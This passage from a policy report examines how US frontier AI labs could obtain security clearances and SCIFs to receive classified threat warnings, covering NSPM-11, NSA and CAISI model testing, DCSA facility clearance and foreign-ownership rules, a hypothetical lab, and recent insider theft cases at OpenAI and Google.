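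Agencies could also share threat intelligence with the secret parts removed, or brief cleared staff in full, perhaps in a government building. Trump evidently considers this sharing important. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but he listed threat intelligence sharing among the possible exceptions.

The memorandum's phrase "joint AI red-team exercises" is also ambiguous. In the AI industry, red-teaming usually means trying to get a model to do something dangerous, but Harris and Harris wanted the NSA to try to break into the labs themselves. A lab could pass the first kind of test while its network remained easy to break into.

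The only specific threat Trump named in section 4(c) is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A company can distill a rival's model by sending it huge numbers of questions through the rival's public service, often from many accounts. This doesn't require access to the weights, so a guarded site would do little to stop it. Intelligence about who runs the accounts could help, and a small cleared team might be useful for receiving it.

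### Computers for the agencies, and a secret annex

Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 deals with the government's own computing. It gave White House officials 90 days, until September 3, to produce a roadmap for getting national security agencies enough advanced computing power. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money.

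Such facilities could closely resemble the government-owned SL5 data centers in IFP's plan, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum says they are meant to "run future AI systems at scale". Neither the memorandum nor the *Fact Sheet* provides for labs to train or store their own commercial models there, so the facilities would protect a lab's original weights only if a later decision opened them to companies.

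The memorandum also directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI. The White House's Action Plan similarly recommended collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier projects. This can show officials how close a rival is to American models. Nevo's plan instead called for intelligence on who is trying to steal, alter or sabotage American models. The same agencies could collect both kinds, but a report on what a Chinese model can do doesn't help a lab find a spy.

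Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, due within 90 days. The annex could include arrangements for clearances or secure rooms, but there is no public evidence that it does.

### The AI Security Center

The AI Security Center is now mainly responsible for carrying out the offer to the labs. The NSA created it in 2023 to help protect AI in national security systems and the defense industry. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, the center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defense contractors, other companies and federal agencies against foreign hackers.

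So the center already has experience working with private companies, and it belongs to an agency with unusually deep technical expertise. According to Horizon, it also helps CAISI evaluate models and advises a new NSA and Cyber Command project on how to run commercial AI safely on the most highly classified systems. A lab that calls the center about a suspected break-in would therefore compete for attention with the government's own AI projects.

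The 120-day deadline for the partnerships was October 3, 2026. As of October 7, there was no public list of partner companies or description of what any of them receives. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because Trump didn't require them to publish the partnerships, and both sides may prefer secrecy. The NSA's deputy director was similarly discreet about a related program, discussing the agency's key role in voluntary model testing without saying which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

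Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether section 4(c) has produced a standing liaison at any lab.

### Secret tests

The testing program comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before NSPM-11. The order sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then share these models with the government under a voluntary framework. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, the government invites developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. The order bars reading any of its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of models, as the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* stresses.

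A lab can take part without cleared staff by giving government testers access to a model and waiting for an unclassified answer. But that leaves it in a weak position if it dislikes the answer. If the NSA decides that a new model has crossed the threshold, for example, the lab will want to know which tasks the model completed, whether the testers had removed its safeguards, and whether changing the model would change the result. If the tasks and the threshold are classified, only cleared employees with a need to know can discuss them, and only in an approved place.

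The engineers who built a model are best able to fix it, but most of them probably have no clearance. If a test uncovers a real problem, a few cleared colleagues would have to turn the secret finding into instructions that everyone else may read, much as a small cleared team would with warnings about spies.

CAISI's agreements create a similar need. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow government evaluators to test models before and after release. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements also support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from several agencies taking part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none so that evaluators could see what the models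 could do.

Edwards did not report how many of the 40 involved classified material, and some could have been entirely unclassified. The figure shows that labs already cooperate with government testers on a large scale, but it is poor evidence of how often they need clearances to do so.

Losing control of a model is also more dangerous when its safeguards have been removed. If the government tests a copy on its own computers, the lab has to trust the government to keep it secure. If the government connects to the model at the lab, the lab's ordinary defenses still protect it, but the testers may be unable to use secret questions without revealing them to the lab's systems. An accredited facility, either at the government's site or at the lab, could solve the problem. Horizon names the national laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia as possible sites for classified evaluations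 because they already have the facilities and the weapons expertise. Labs that tested there would not need to build their own SCIFs, but they would still need to send cleared staff.

A lab is likely to need more staff who can discuss secret results if more testing moves to the NSA. The NSA is an intelligence agency, while CAISI belongs to a civilian department and much of its work with companies can be unclassified. Under the executive order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on the classified tests, and CAISI's parent body, NIST, is only consulted. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others argued for a civilian agency to handle evaluations, and that CAISI's future role was still uncertain in June. By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" models, according to the headline on DiMolfetta's report.

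The executive order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators will work with it to scan software for flaws, verify the flaws and decide which fixes to release first. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares it with the information-sharing center in the Action Plan. The clearinghouse's main purpose is to fix other organizations' software with AI, though it may give labs another regular contact in government.

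### Secret networks and secret training data

The Pentagon, as a customer, may create the largest demand for cleared staff. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's summary of NSPM-11. If an analyst reports that a model misread a secret document, an engineer may need to see the document to understand the mistake.

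The Pentagon's plans to have companies train models on classified data would go further. A trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so the government would probably have to treat the finished weights as classified too. The lab would have to train the model on approved computers, and any employee who inspected the data or the weights would need the right clearance. The work might take place at a government site, but it would still take time from some of the lab's skilled engineers.

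This work doesn't protect the models the lab keeps for its other customers, but it can make later protection easier. An agency can warn a lab about a spy much more easily if a trusted employee there already holds a clearance. The agency would still have to decide that this person needs to know, and the employee might work in sales or customer support rather than security. But the lab would not have to start a clearance investigation during an emergency.

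### What the labs have disclosed

The labs say little about their own cleared staff, and most of what they do say concerns government customers.

OpenAI has given the clearest description of its cleared staff. When it announced its agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, it said that its cleared engineers would work with the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would also be involved. It presented this as a way to keep some influence over how the Pentagon used its models. The statement shows that OpenAI has cleared employees, including some outside sales and support, but not how many.

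Anthropic reached classified users in 2024 through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon, which already ran approved systems for secret data. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for national security agencies, and said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. Partners can do some of the work that requires cleared staff, so a lab's presence on a classified network doesn't prove that it has its own facility clearance or SCIF.

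The Department of Energy's national laboratories have also hosted commercial models at secure, government-owned sites. Horizon credits the laboratories with the first use of frontier models in classified settings.

An outsider can't learn from these announcements how many people at each lab hold clearances, at what level, or whether any of them work to protect the lab's own weights. The last point matters most, because a lab can have engineers cleared for Pentagon work without having a small cleared team that protects its weights.

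### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will coordinate the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

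Trump's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), names three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton, a lawyer who formerly ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry.

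Clayton's other job may matter more here, because his office writes the standards for SCIFs and the rules on who may see compartmented intelligence. As NSPM-11 requires, the personnel office is setting up a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work. Together, the force's leaders have some of the authority needed to give lab staff faster clearances or access to shared secure rooms, but Trump's announcement doesn't mention either.

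The force's first task is a report. Clayton said it would have 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The force's charter, which the Wall Street Journal obtained, also covers how companies now report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The force is to recommend how the government can respond better under its existing powers.

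That review could lead to a proper liaison for labs, which currently have to deal with a confusing number of offices. The FBI investigates break-ins, and the AI Security Center offers help with defense. CAISI and the NSA both test models. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse, and the Action Plan assigned DHS to set up another center for sharing threats. Some of these offices are also short-staffed. Horizon reports that CISA, the DHS agency for civilian cyber defense, lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

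A single coordinator could at least tell labs whom to call, but it would need people who can pass on secret information quickly, and the labs would need people who can receive it. Because the charter focuses on reporting, information might also flow mainly from the labs to the government.

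## How does a company become cleared, and where would an AI lab struggle?

A lab that wants cleared staff would normally have to join the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), the system under which private companies hold government secrets. President George H. W. Bush created it in 1993. The National Archives' text of *Executive Order 12829* (1993, as amended) gives the program's purpose as protecting classified information that federal agencies release to their contractors, licensees and grantees. A lab that mainly wants help protecting its own models fits this purpose badly and would have difficulty from the first step.

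### Finding a sponsor

The detailed rules are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR. DCSA applies them to most companies.

A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance and can't apply for one itself. According to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the sponsor must be either a government customer or a company that already holds a clearance. The sponsor must also have work in mind that the company can't do, or can't bid for, without access to classified information.

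In Pentagon contracts, a form called DD 254 sets out the security requirements and the clearance level. Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for young companies, describes this form as the basis for the "need" that DCSA looks for. A flow chart that DCSA (2024) showed to small businesses begins with a contract award, but the rule also allows sponsorship during bidding.

The company must also be a US legal entity located in the United States, with a record of lawful conduct. It must not be under so much foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that clearing it would be against the national interest. An American AI lab would easily meet the first two conditions, but meeting the FOCI condition could take a lot of work.

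### From sponsorship to clearance

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company uploads corporate documents and forms. The most important for a lab is Standard Form 328, which covers foreign interests. Sheppard Mullin (2016), a law firm writing under an earlier version of the rules, said the facts that matter include foreign holdings of 10 percent or more, non-US citizens on the board or in senior management, and any power foreign interests have over the choice of directors.

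Jones writes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a recruitment blog, that the forms are due by day 20. DCSA gives companies until day 45 to request background investigations of their key managers. Jones reports that DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete.

DCSA then sorts the cases. In its 2024 briefing, it described about 80 percent as simple and the rest as complex or showing signs of risk. A frontier lab with foreign investors would probably be in the second group.

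Three key managers must hold clearances at the same level as the company's and, barring exceptional circumstances, be US citizens. The senior management official is responsible for the whole facility and can't delegate that responsibility. The facility security officer runs the daily security measures, and a third official runs a program to detect insider threats. One person may fill more than one of these posts.

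DCSA also looks at anyone else who can influence the company's management or its classified work, such as directors and majority shareholders. It can require them to obtain clearances, or it can let the board formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board has to affirm that the person will have no access. It also has to affirm that the person's position gives them no way to harm the company's classified work, which can be harder.

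DCSA issues the facility clearance after it has vetted the company, cleared the key managers, resolved any FOCI problem and held an orientation meeting. It may grant an interim clearance earlier. With either clearance, the company still needs separate approval to store classified documents in its offices. It doesn't need that approval if its staff see classified information only at a government site or another contractor's premises.

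### Clearing employees

The company then proposes employees for clearance. It may propose only the minimum number that its classified work requires, and federal regulations (eCFR) forbid using the process to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A lab therefore can't clear twenty engineers in case an emergency comes up later.

Each candidate fills in the government's long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. A successful candidate signs a nondisclosure agreement before seeing classified information. For SCI, the agency that controls the information must also decide whether to grant access.

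Employees who aren't US citizens can't get an ordinary clearance. In rare cases, DCSA may grant a limited access authorization to a noncitizen with unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. This authorization never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, so a foreign researcher can't use it to hear an intelligence agency's warning about spies.

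The company's duties continue after everyone has a clearance. DCSA inspects the company from time to time, sometimes without notice. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies the result. It must tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible spying or sabotage at any of its locations. It must also tell DCSA about suspicious approaches to cleared employees and about adverse information on them, even after they leave.

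DCSA can end a company's facility clearance when the company no longer needs classified information. A lab could therefore lose access to classified warnings when an unrelated contract ends.

### What foreign owners have to give up

DCSA treats a company as being under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to make decisions that could expose secrets or harm classified work. A foreign government's power counts even if it has never used it. DCSA considers the country's record of espionage, the sensitivity of the information and the size of the foreign stake, among other factors.

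Even without foreign shareholders, a company may be under foreign influence if it depends on a foreign lender or earns much of its income from one foreign customer. DCSA can ask the company to change the loan, find other customers or separate the division that does classified work from the rest.

The table lists the five main remedies for having foreign shareholders, from lightest to heaviest. It draws on eCFR and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

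| Remedy | Typical case | What it takes from the foreign owner | Effect on the company's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to appoint a director | Any access to classified information | No special limit |
| Security control agreement | The owner doesn't control the company but may appoint a director | Access, plus any say in the board's new security committee | No special limit |
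| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | Access and a majority on the board; outside directors monitor its decisions | The most sensitive categories, including Top Secret and SCI, may need a further national interest decision |
| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Its votes, which cleared US citizens cast independently | No special limit |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | Its votes and legal title to its shares | No special limit |

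A board resolution places little burden on an investor. DCSA's example is a British citizen who owns 10 percent of the voting stock and can't appoint a director. The board identifies him and his shares, certifies that he has no access to secrets, and renews the certification every year. A remedy may become necessary at a stake as low as 5 percent, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Investors who can veto board decisions may require a stronger remedy.

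A stricter form of board resolution, the special board resolution, is the most common FOCI remedy that DCSA oversees, according to *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide from the security consultancy ISI Defense.

DCSA's example of a security control agreement involves a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent of a company and appoints a director. The corporation keeps its board seat, but the board must add at least one outside director, a cleared US citizen with no earlier ties to either company. Outside directors and cleared executives form a permanent security committee. Management needs the committee chairman's approval to appoint or replace the facility security officer.

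A special security agreement works similarly, but it is for an owner who controls the company, and it still lets that owner take part in running the business. If the company needs Top Secret information, DCSA may first have to decide that access is in the national interest. For SCI, it also asks ODNI to agree. Current regulations assign the national-interest decision to the agency overseeing the company's clearance, although DCSA's guidance page, which refers to an older manual, leaves it to the contracting agency.

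A proxy agreement removes the limit on access by taking control away from the owner. Three approved US citizens join the board and cast the owner's votes. The owner still approves a few major decisions, including mergers, the sale of most of the assets and bankruptcy filings, but otherwise does little more than receive the financial benefits. A voting trust is nearly the same, but the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees.

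These heavier agreements would suit some AI investors badly. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the company must be able to operate as a viable business independently of its foreign owner. If that owner also supplied most of a lab's money or computing power, it would have to let the lab get them elsewhere, or the lab would at least have to show that it could.

All the remedies except the board resolution also require a technology control plan for keeping non-US employees and visitors away from information they aren't authorized to see. The plan may include special badges, escorts and separate work areas. DCSA may also require the company to keep its communications separate from its foreign owner's, including by using separate email servers. DCSA meets the security committee at least once a year to review how the arrangement is working.

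### Getting approval for a SCIF

A facility clearance doesn't entitle a company to build a SCIF. The rules for SCI apply through specific contracts, and the company has to accept a contract's security terms before anyone will discuss accrediting a room. According to Adamo Security, a SCIF consultancy, the government assigns an accrediting official once the sponsor issues a DD 254 that calls for a SCIF.

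The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2026) lists the planning steps in order. Someone identifies a need, and the accrediting official agrees to sponsor the project. The project team assesses the risks and starts a construction security plan to protect the site while builders work on it. The team then completes checklists on the construction and on stray electronic signals, gets the concept approved, and only then invites bids.

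Concept approval may be a serious obstacle. In a guide to military projects, NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's construction command, explains that concept approval certifies that there is a clear operational need and that no existing SCIF can meet it. Agencies may handle private labs differently, but they would have good reason to ask the same questions. A lab that wants a room for one briefing a month would have a weak case if a suitable SCIF were across town.

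In military projects, a site security manager is in charge of security during construction. NAVFAC has this person assemble the paperwork, such as the construction plan, a detailed checklist of the finished facility and any requests for waivers. Under NAVFAC's separate guidance on managing construction, accreditation starts in the planning phase and should be complete by the time the builders hand over the room.

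A company could build the same room first and look for a sponsor later. Adamo Security calls starting without the official's approval "build on risk". The official might want different shielding, or proof of how the builders kept the site secure, and the company can't supply that proof if nobody kept records.

### An invented lab goes through the process

Suppose a lab called Marram has its head office in San Francisco and an American chief executive. A Dutch technology company owns 20 percent of its voting stock and appoints one director, a Dutch citizen. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 8 percent and has no board seat. The chief scientist is Canadian. The head of model training grew up in China and later became a US citizen.

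Marram has no classified contract. It wants a SCIF in its office and Top Secret clearances with SCI access for three American security engineers. It hopes the NSA will then tell them which foreign services are trying to steal Marram's weights and how.

#### The sponsor

Marram stops immediately. It can't ask DCSA to clear it, and its wish to protect its own weights isn't a government contract.

Companies usually solve this by taking on classified work. Marram could sell its model to the Pentagon, or become a subcontractor to a cloud company that already has a clearance and can sponsor it. But the sponsor would have to give Marram real work that requires access to secrets, and DCSA would clear only the people who do that work. If three engineers were cleared to maintain a model for military analysts, the NSA would still have to decide that they should hear about attacks on Marram.

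A better fit would be an agreement that makes protecting Marram the classified work. The sponsorship rule covers agreements as well as contracts, and President Trump has told agencies to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. The NSA might therefore sign a partnership agreement with Marram under NSPM-11 that includes secret threat briefings, then sponsor the company because it needs the briefings to take part. This reading of the rule is plausible, but DCSA would have to accept that the briefings meet a legitimate government need.

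eCFR also allows a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance. The agency has to show a compelling need, explain the limits and formally accept the risk. That could suit Marram's request for warnings quite well. It wouldn't spare Marram the other steps, since the company must still meet the ordinary conditions.

#### The foreign investors

If the NSA agrees to sponsor Marram, the company has to use Form 328 to disclose both investors, its Dutch director and probably its Canadian chief scientist.

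The Gulf fund might need only a board resolution, because it holds a small stake and can't appoint anyone. DCSA could still ask for more because a foreign government owns the fund. If the fund also lends Marram money or provides its data centers, DCSA will want to know whether the fund could use that dependence to influence the company.

Because the Dutch company has a board seat, Marram would probably need a security control agreement. Marram would have to recruit an outside director, set up the security committee and write a technology control plan. Its investors would keep their shares and their ordinary voting rights. The agreement would not stop the three engineers from receiving SCI.

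Marram would be in a much worse position if the Dutch company controlled it. The Dutch company could accept a special security agreement, which would make Marram's access to SCI depend on approval from DCSA and ODNI, or it could hand its votes to outsiders under a proxy agreement. An investor that had paid billions for influence over a leading AI company might refuse both.

#### The directors and managers

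The chief executive needs a clearance if he serves as senior management official. The board can't vote to permanently exclude the holder of that post from the requirement. If he objects to the investigation or fails it, Marram must appoint someone else who has real authority over the facility.

The Dutch director is easier to deal with. Marram's board can exclude him from classified information, and he can still vote on ordinary business. He would have to leave the room whenever the board discussed anything classified.

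The Canadian chief scientist may cause more trouble. If DCSA counts him among the people who influence Marram's management, the board must exclude him and affirm that his position gives him no way to harm the classified work. That would be simple if Marram were building a translation tool for the Army. The board could hardly affirm it if the work is protecting Marram's weights, because he may decide which researchers use the weights and where the next model trains, and those decisions affect how well the weights are protected.

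Marram could give those decisions to a cleared American executive, which would change who runs part of its research. It could also try to put the classified work in a separate subsidiary. AUECO (2022), an association of university export control officers, suggests a similar arrangement for universities that don't want to clear the whole institution. The separate body must have enough legal and financial independence.

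DCSA would assess the subsidiary and its parent separately, and might let the parent's board exclude the parent from access to classified information. This works well when the subsidiary serves outside customers, but less well for guarding the parent's own models, because the subsidiary's staff could learn about a threat to computers they don't control and be unable to explain it to the people who do.

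#### The employees

The three American engineers can apply, and DCSA may give them temporary clearances while it finishes the investigations. The agency in charge of the relevant intelligence has to separately approve their access to SCI.

The head of training can apply too. A naturalization certificate counts as proof of citizenship under the regulations, and her birth in China doesn't automatically disqualify her. Investigators would probably look closely at any family or financial ties there. Marram must also show that she needs the information for the agreed work, since it can't clear her simply because she is important.

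The Canadian chief scientist can't hear the warnings, because even a limited access authorization would exclude intelligence, and DCSA doesn't give temporary clearances to non-citizens. He can become a US citizen if he qualifies, or rely on the engineers for instructions with the secrets removed. If he refuses to reorganize a training run without knowing why, the engineers will need the chief executive's support.

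#### The room

Marram now asks for its SCIF. The NSA may well reply that three people who need occasional briefings can use a room in a government building. The engineers would still need clearances and Marram a facility clearance, but the company wouldn't have to store secrets or build anything.

If the NSA wants to send urgent reports every day, Marram has a better argument for its own room. It would then go through concept approval, planning and inspections before the room could receive its first secret report, and would end up with the small cleared team and SCIF it wanted.

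### Cleared to protect someone else's secrets

As Marram's experience shows, the main mismatch is that the government clears companies to handle government secrets, while most of the proposals aim to protect the labs' own weights and research.

A facility clearance doesn't turn that research into classified information. The eCFR limits classification to information the government owns, produces, controls or commissions. A company that believes its own discovery should be secret can protect it and submit it to an interested agency, but to qualify for classification, the discovery must also incorporate classified information the company had already received. Nuclear research is an exception, because the Department of Energy can classify some privately produced information under the Atomic Energy Act.

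Ordinary model weights don't meet these conditions. DCSA's inspectors would therefore examine how the lab handles government documents, not whether a foreign intelligence service could copy its best model. A lab might pass every inspection because a few careful engineers keep those documents locked up, and still have poor security on its training cluster. Some duties, such as running an insider threat program and reporting suspected spying at any site, would help a little to protect both the documents and the weights.

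The regulation already requires a cleared company's senior management official to make decisions "based on classified threat reporting", but it presents this as part of protecting classified information. For an AI lab, a report about someone trying to steal model weights rather than government documents might be more valuable.

The mismatch is less serious for labs that already work on the Pentagon's classified networks, because they have customers who can sponsor them. Their main difficulty is getting an agency to use the channel to protect the labs themselves.

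A lab without government customers has a much harder time getting cleared. It may have to sell to the military or an intelligence agency before it can receive secret warnings about its own security. A lab that declines such work for ethical or commercial reasons could train an equally dangerous model and attract the same spies, so from a security point of view it makes little sense to warn only the labs with defense business.

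### Ways around the contract

One existing program deals with this problem more directly by sharing classified information with companies in critical infrastructure. A 2015 amendment to Executive Order 12829 provided for it, and its stated purpose in the regulations is to share cybersecurity information with infrastructure partners. The Secretary of Homeland Security can decide who qualifies for a clearance under the program and which organizations take part.

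This is close to what a small cleared team needs, since participants join to defend their own systems. DHS also takes over duties that a facility security officer would normally handle, which could save a lab some work. The regulations separately exempt these companies from the ordinary facility clearance rules.

DHS would first have to accept a lab as a partner. A clearance through the program wouldn't by itself give the lab access to every intelligence report, because the National Archives text leaves authority over SCI with the Director of National Intelligence. DHS could probably use the program to explain many network attacks to the lab, but reports from a secret human source might remain unavailable.

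Agencies can also clear individuals they engage directly. eCFR excludes consultants to government agencies from the industrial program, so each agency handles their clearances under its own procedures. AUECO describes a similar option in which the sponsor clears a university employee through a joint appointment. An agency could try this with a lab's head of security. She would still have to keep classified information from her uncleared employer, and her two roles might conflict if the agency wanted information the lab preferred not to share.

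Not all of the proposals from labs and researchers address the sponsorship problem. Anthropic asked the government to speed up clearances, and Nevo also wanted faster ones for key staff. Faster processing would help an engineer whose application is pending, but not a lab that can't apply because it has no sponsor. Gekker and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem by suggesting that the government help labs obtain facility clearances.

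The proposed grants for sharing security costs might also help with sponsorship. Executive Order 12829 covers grantees as well as contractors, so an agency could offer a grant for protecting frontier models and make classified threat information part of the work. The lab would then have a government requirement that matched its reason for seeking clearance. DCSA would still have to settle the questions about investors and managers.

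A direct change to the rule could let an agency sponsor a company because a foreign state is likely to attack it, even if the company does no government work. Under Executive Order 12829, the Secretary of Defense could make this change by amending the manual if ODNI, DHS, the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed. If these officials and agencies thought the program's stated purpose was too narrow, the president could widen it by executive order, as the 2015 amendment did for critical infrastructure.

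Such a change would remove Marram's first obstacle but leave the others. Its investors would still need a FOCI agreement, and its Canadian chief scientist still couldn't attend the briefing. Changing those rules would be harder to justify, because they exist to protect the intelligence sources that the briefing would put at risk.

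## Would they stop theft and spying by states?

No lab has publicly run a closed development site, so nobody can count the thefts one would prevent. But known thefts suggest where each measure would have hindered a thief. Prosecutors haven't proved that a foreign state was behind the two best-documented cases at AI companies, though a state's spies could use the same methods.

### The recording device at OpenAI

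On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027.

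The recording may have started well before that device was installed. *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that prosecutors said in November that his computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. They also said he seemed to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, a file-sharing service, and that his phone contained a photo of a confidential partnership document. OpenAI has said it saw no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

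Any link to a foreign government is unproven. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* describes an October filing in which prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They left open whether he wanted to make money, help a foreign government, or both. In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan, whom the judge released on a $1 million bond, denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

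A small cleared team could have helped only if an agency had noticed something beforehand and decided to tell OpenAI. A warning that someone close to the Saudi government was recruiting the company's engineers might have prompted an inquiry. There is no public evidence that any agency had such information.

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which searches rooms for bugs, found the recorder during a sweep. OpenAI then called the FBI. Any company can do the same, and can hire such a team without government permission.

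A room built to SCIF standards would have made the alleged bugging much harder. The door would have opened only for authorized people, and the rules would have banned personal electronics. Guards might still have missed a recorder the size of a USB stick unless they searched everyone, but Alfozan would first have had to get into the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the recorder was installed.

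The company later added a camera, which allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on October 5. Forlini reports that by the time of his arrest, OpenAI had put him on leave and restricted his access to parts of the office, but had delayed firing him to avoid disrupting the FBI's investigation. It isn't clear whether those restrictions applied by October 5, but if they did, the doors didn't keep him out.

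A closed development site might not have included this conference room. Executives can discuss a partnership without going near the weights, so a lab that enclosed only its training and storage systems would have left the room in the ordinary office. The case is a better argument for a few secure meeting rooms than for moving model training to a guarded site.

### A year of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors later counted more than 1,000 files. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. Ding did not take model weights, but the files could have helped a rival build the machines to train a model.

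According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google's monitoring didn't detect this at the time. The company became suspicious in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding is appealing. His sentence was a day short of a year in prison.

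A small cleared team probably would not have heard anything in time. Ding was talking to a Chinese startup by mid-2022, but it was a private company that an intelligence agency may have had no reason to watch. His clearest link to the Chinese government came later. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he founded a company in China in 2023 and applied later that year to a government-backed program for attracting technology talent. Even if American intelligence had noticed the application and warned Google, most of the copying would already have been done. Google might still have stopped him from downloading the files to his own computer in December, shortly before he left the company.

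A closed development site would probably have stopped the uploads, because its network has no outside connection. Ding would also have found it harder to hide his absence. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge several times while he was in China, to make it seem that he was at the office. The intern would have had much more trouble at a door that also required a PIN, or in a room where people worked in pairs.

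But this protection depends on which work happens inside the facility. If Google had kept only model weights there, Ding's chip and networking files could have stayed on its ordinary network. The SL5 draft's wider rules for protecting research would probably cover such files, but many hardware and software engineers would then have to work in the facility too. Blocking uploads to personal cloud accounts would have cost far less, but a determined insider could have looked for another way to get the files out.

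Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in August, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although at sentencing he also called it systematic and brazen. An engineer with no proven help from an intelligence service still copied files for a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies, and a trained spy might have been more careful.

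### Remote workers with stolen identities

North Korea gets insiders more cheaply by having its operatives apply for remote technology jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities. An accomplice in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it running in a "laptop farm", so the operative can control it from abroad while appearing to work in the United States. The main aim is usually to earn money for the North Korean government, but the job also gives the operative access to the employer's files.

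This happens on a large scale. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, helped such workers get jobs at 309 American companies, and was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. In June 2025 the Justice Department described another scheme in which someone overseas used a company laptop to reach export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. These companies were not frontier labs, but labs also hire software engineers and use outside contractors.

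Ordinary hiring checks can miss people working for a foreign state. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognize cyberattacks, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the applicant was using a real American's identity. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4's security staff cut it off the same day. The company said it lost no data.

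The FBI publishes the warning signs, so a lab can learn how the scheme works without clearances. A small cleared team might receive more specific information, such as current aliases, addresses or payment accounts. This would be valuable, especially if an employee was using one of the aliases. But investigators could often give the company the same names without classifying them, unless the names came from a source they needed to hide.

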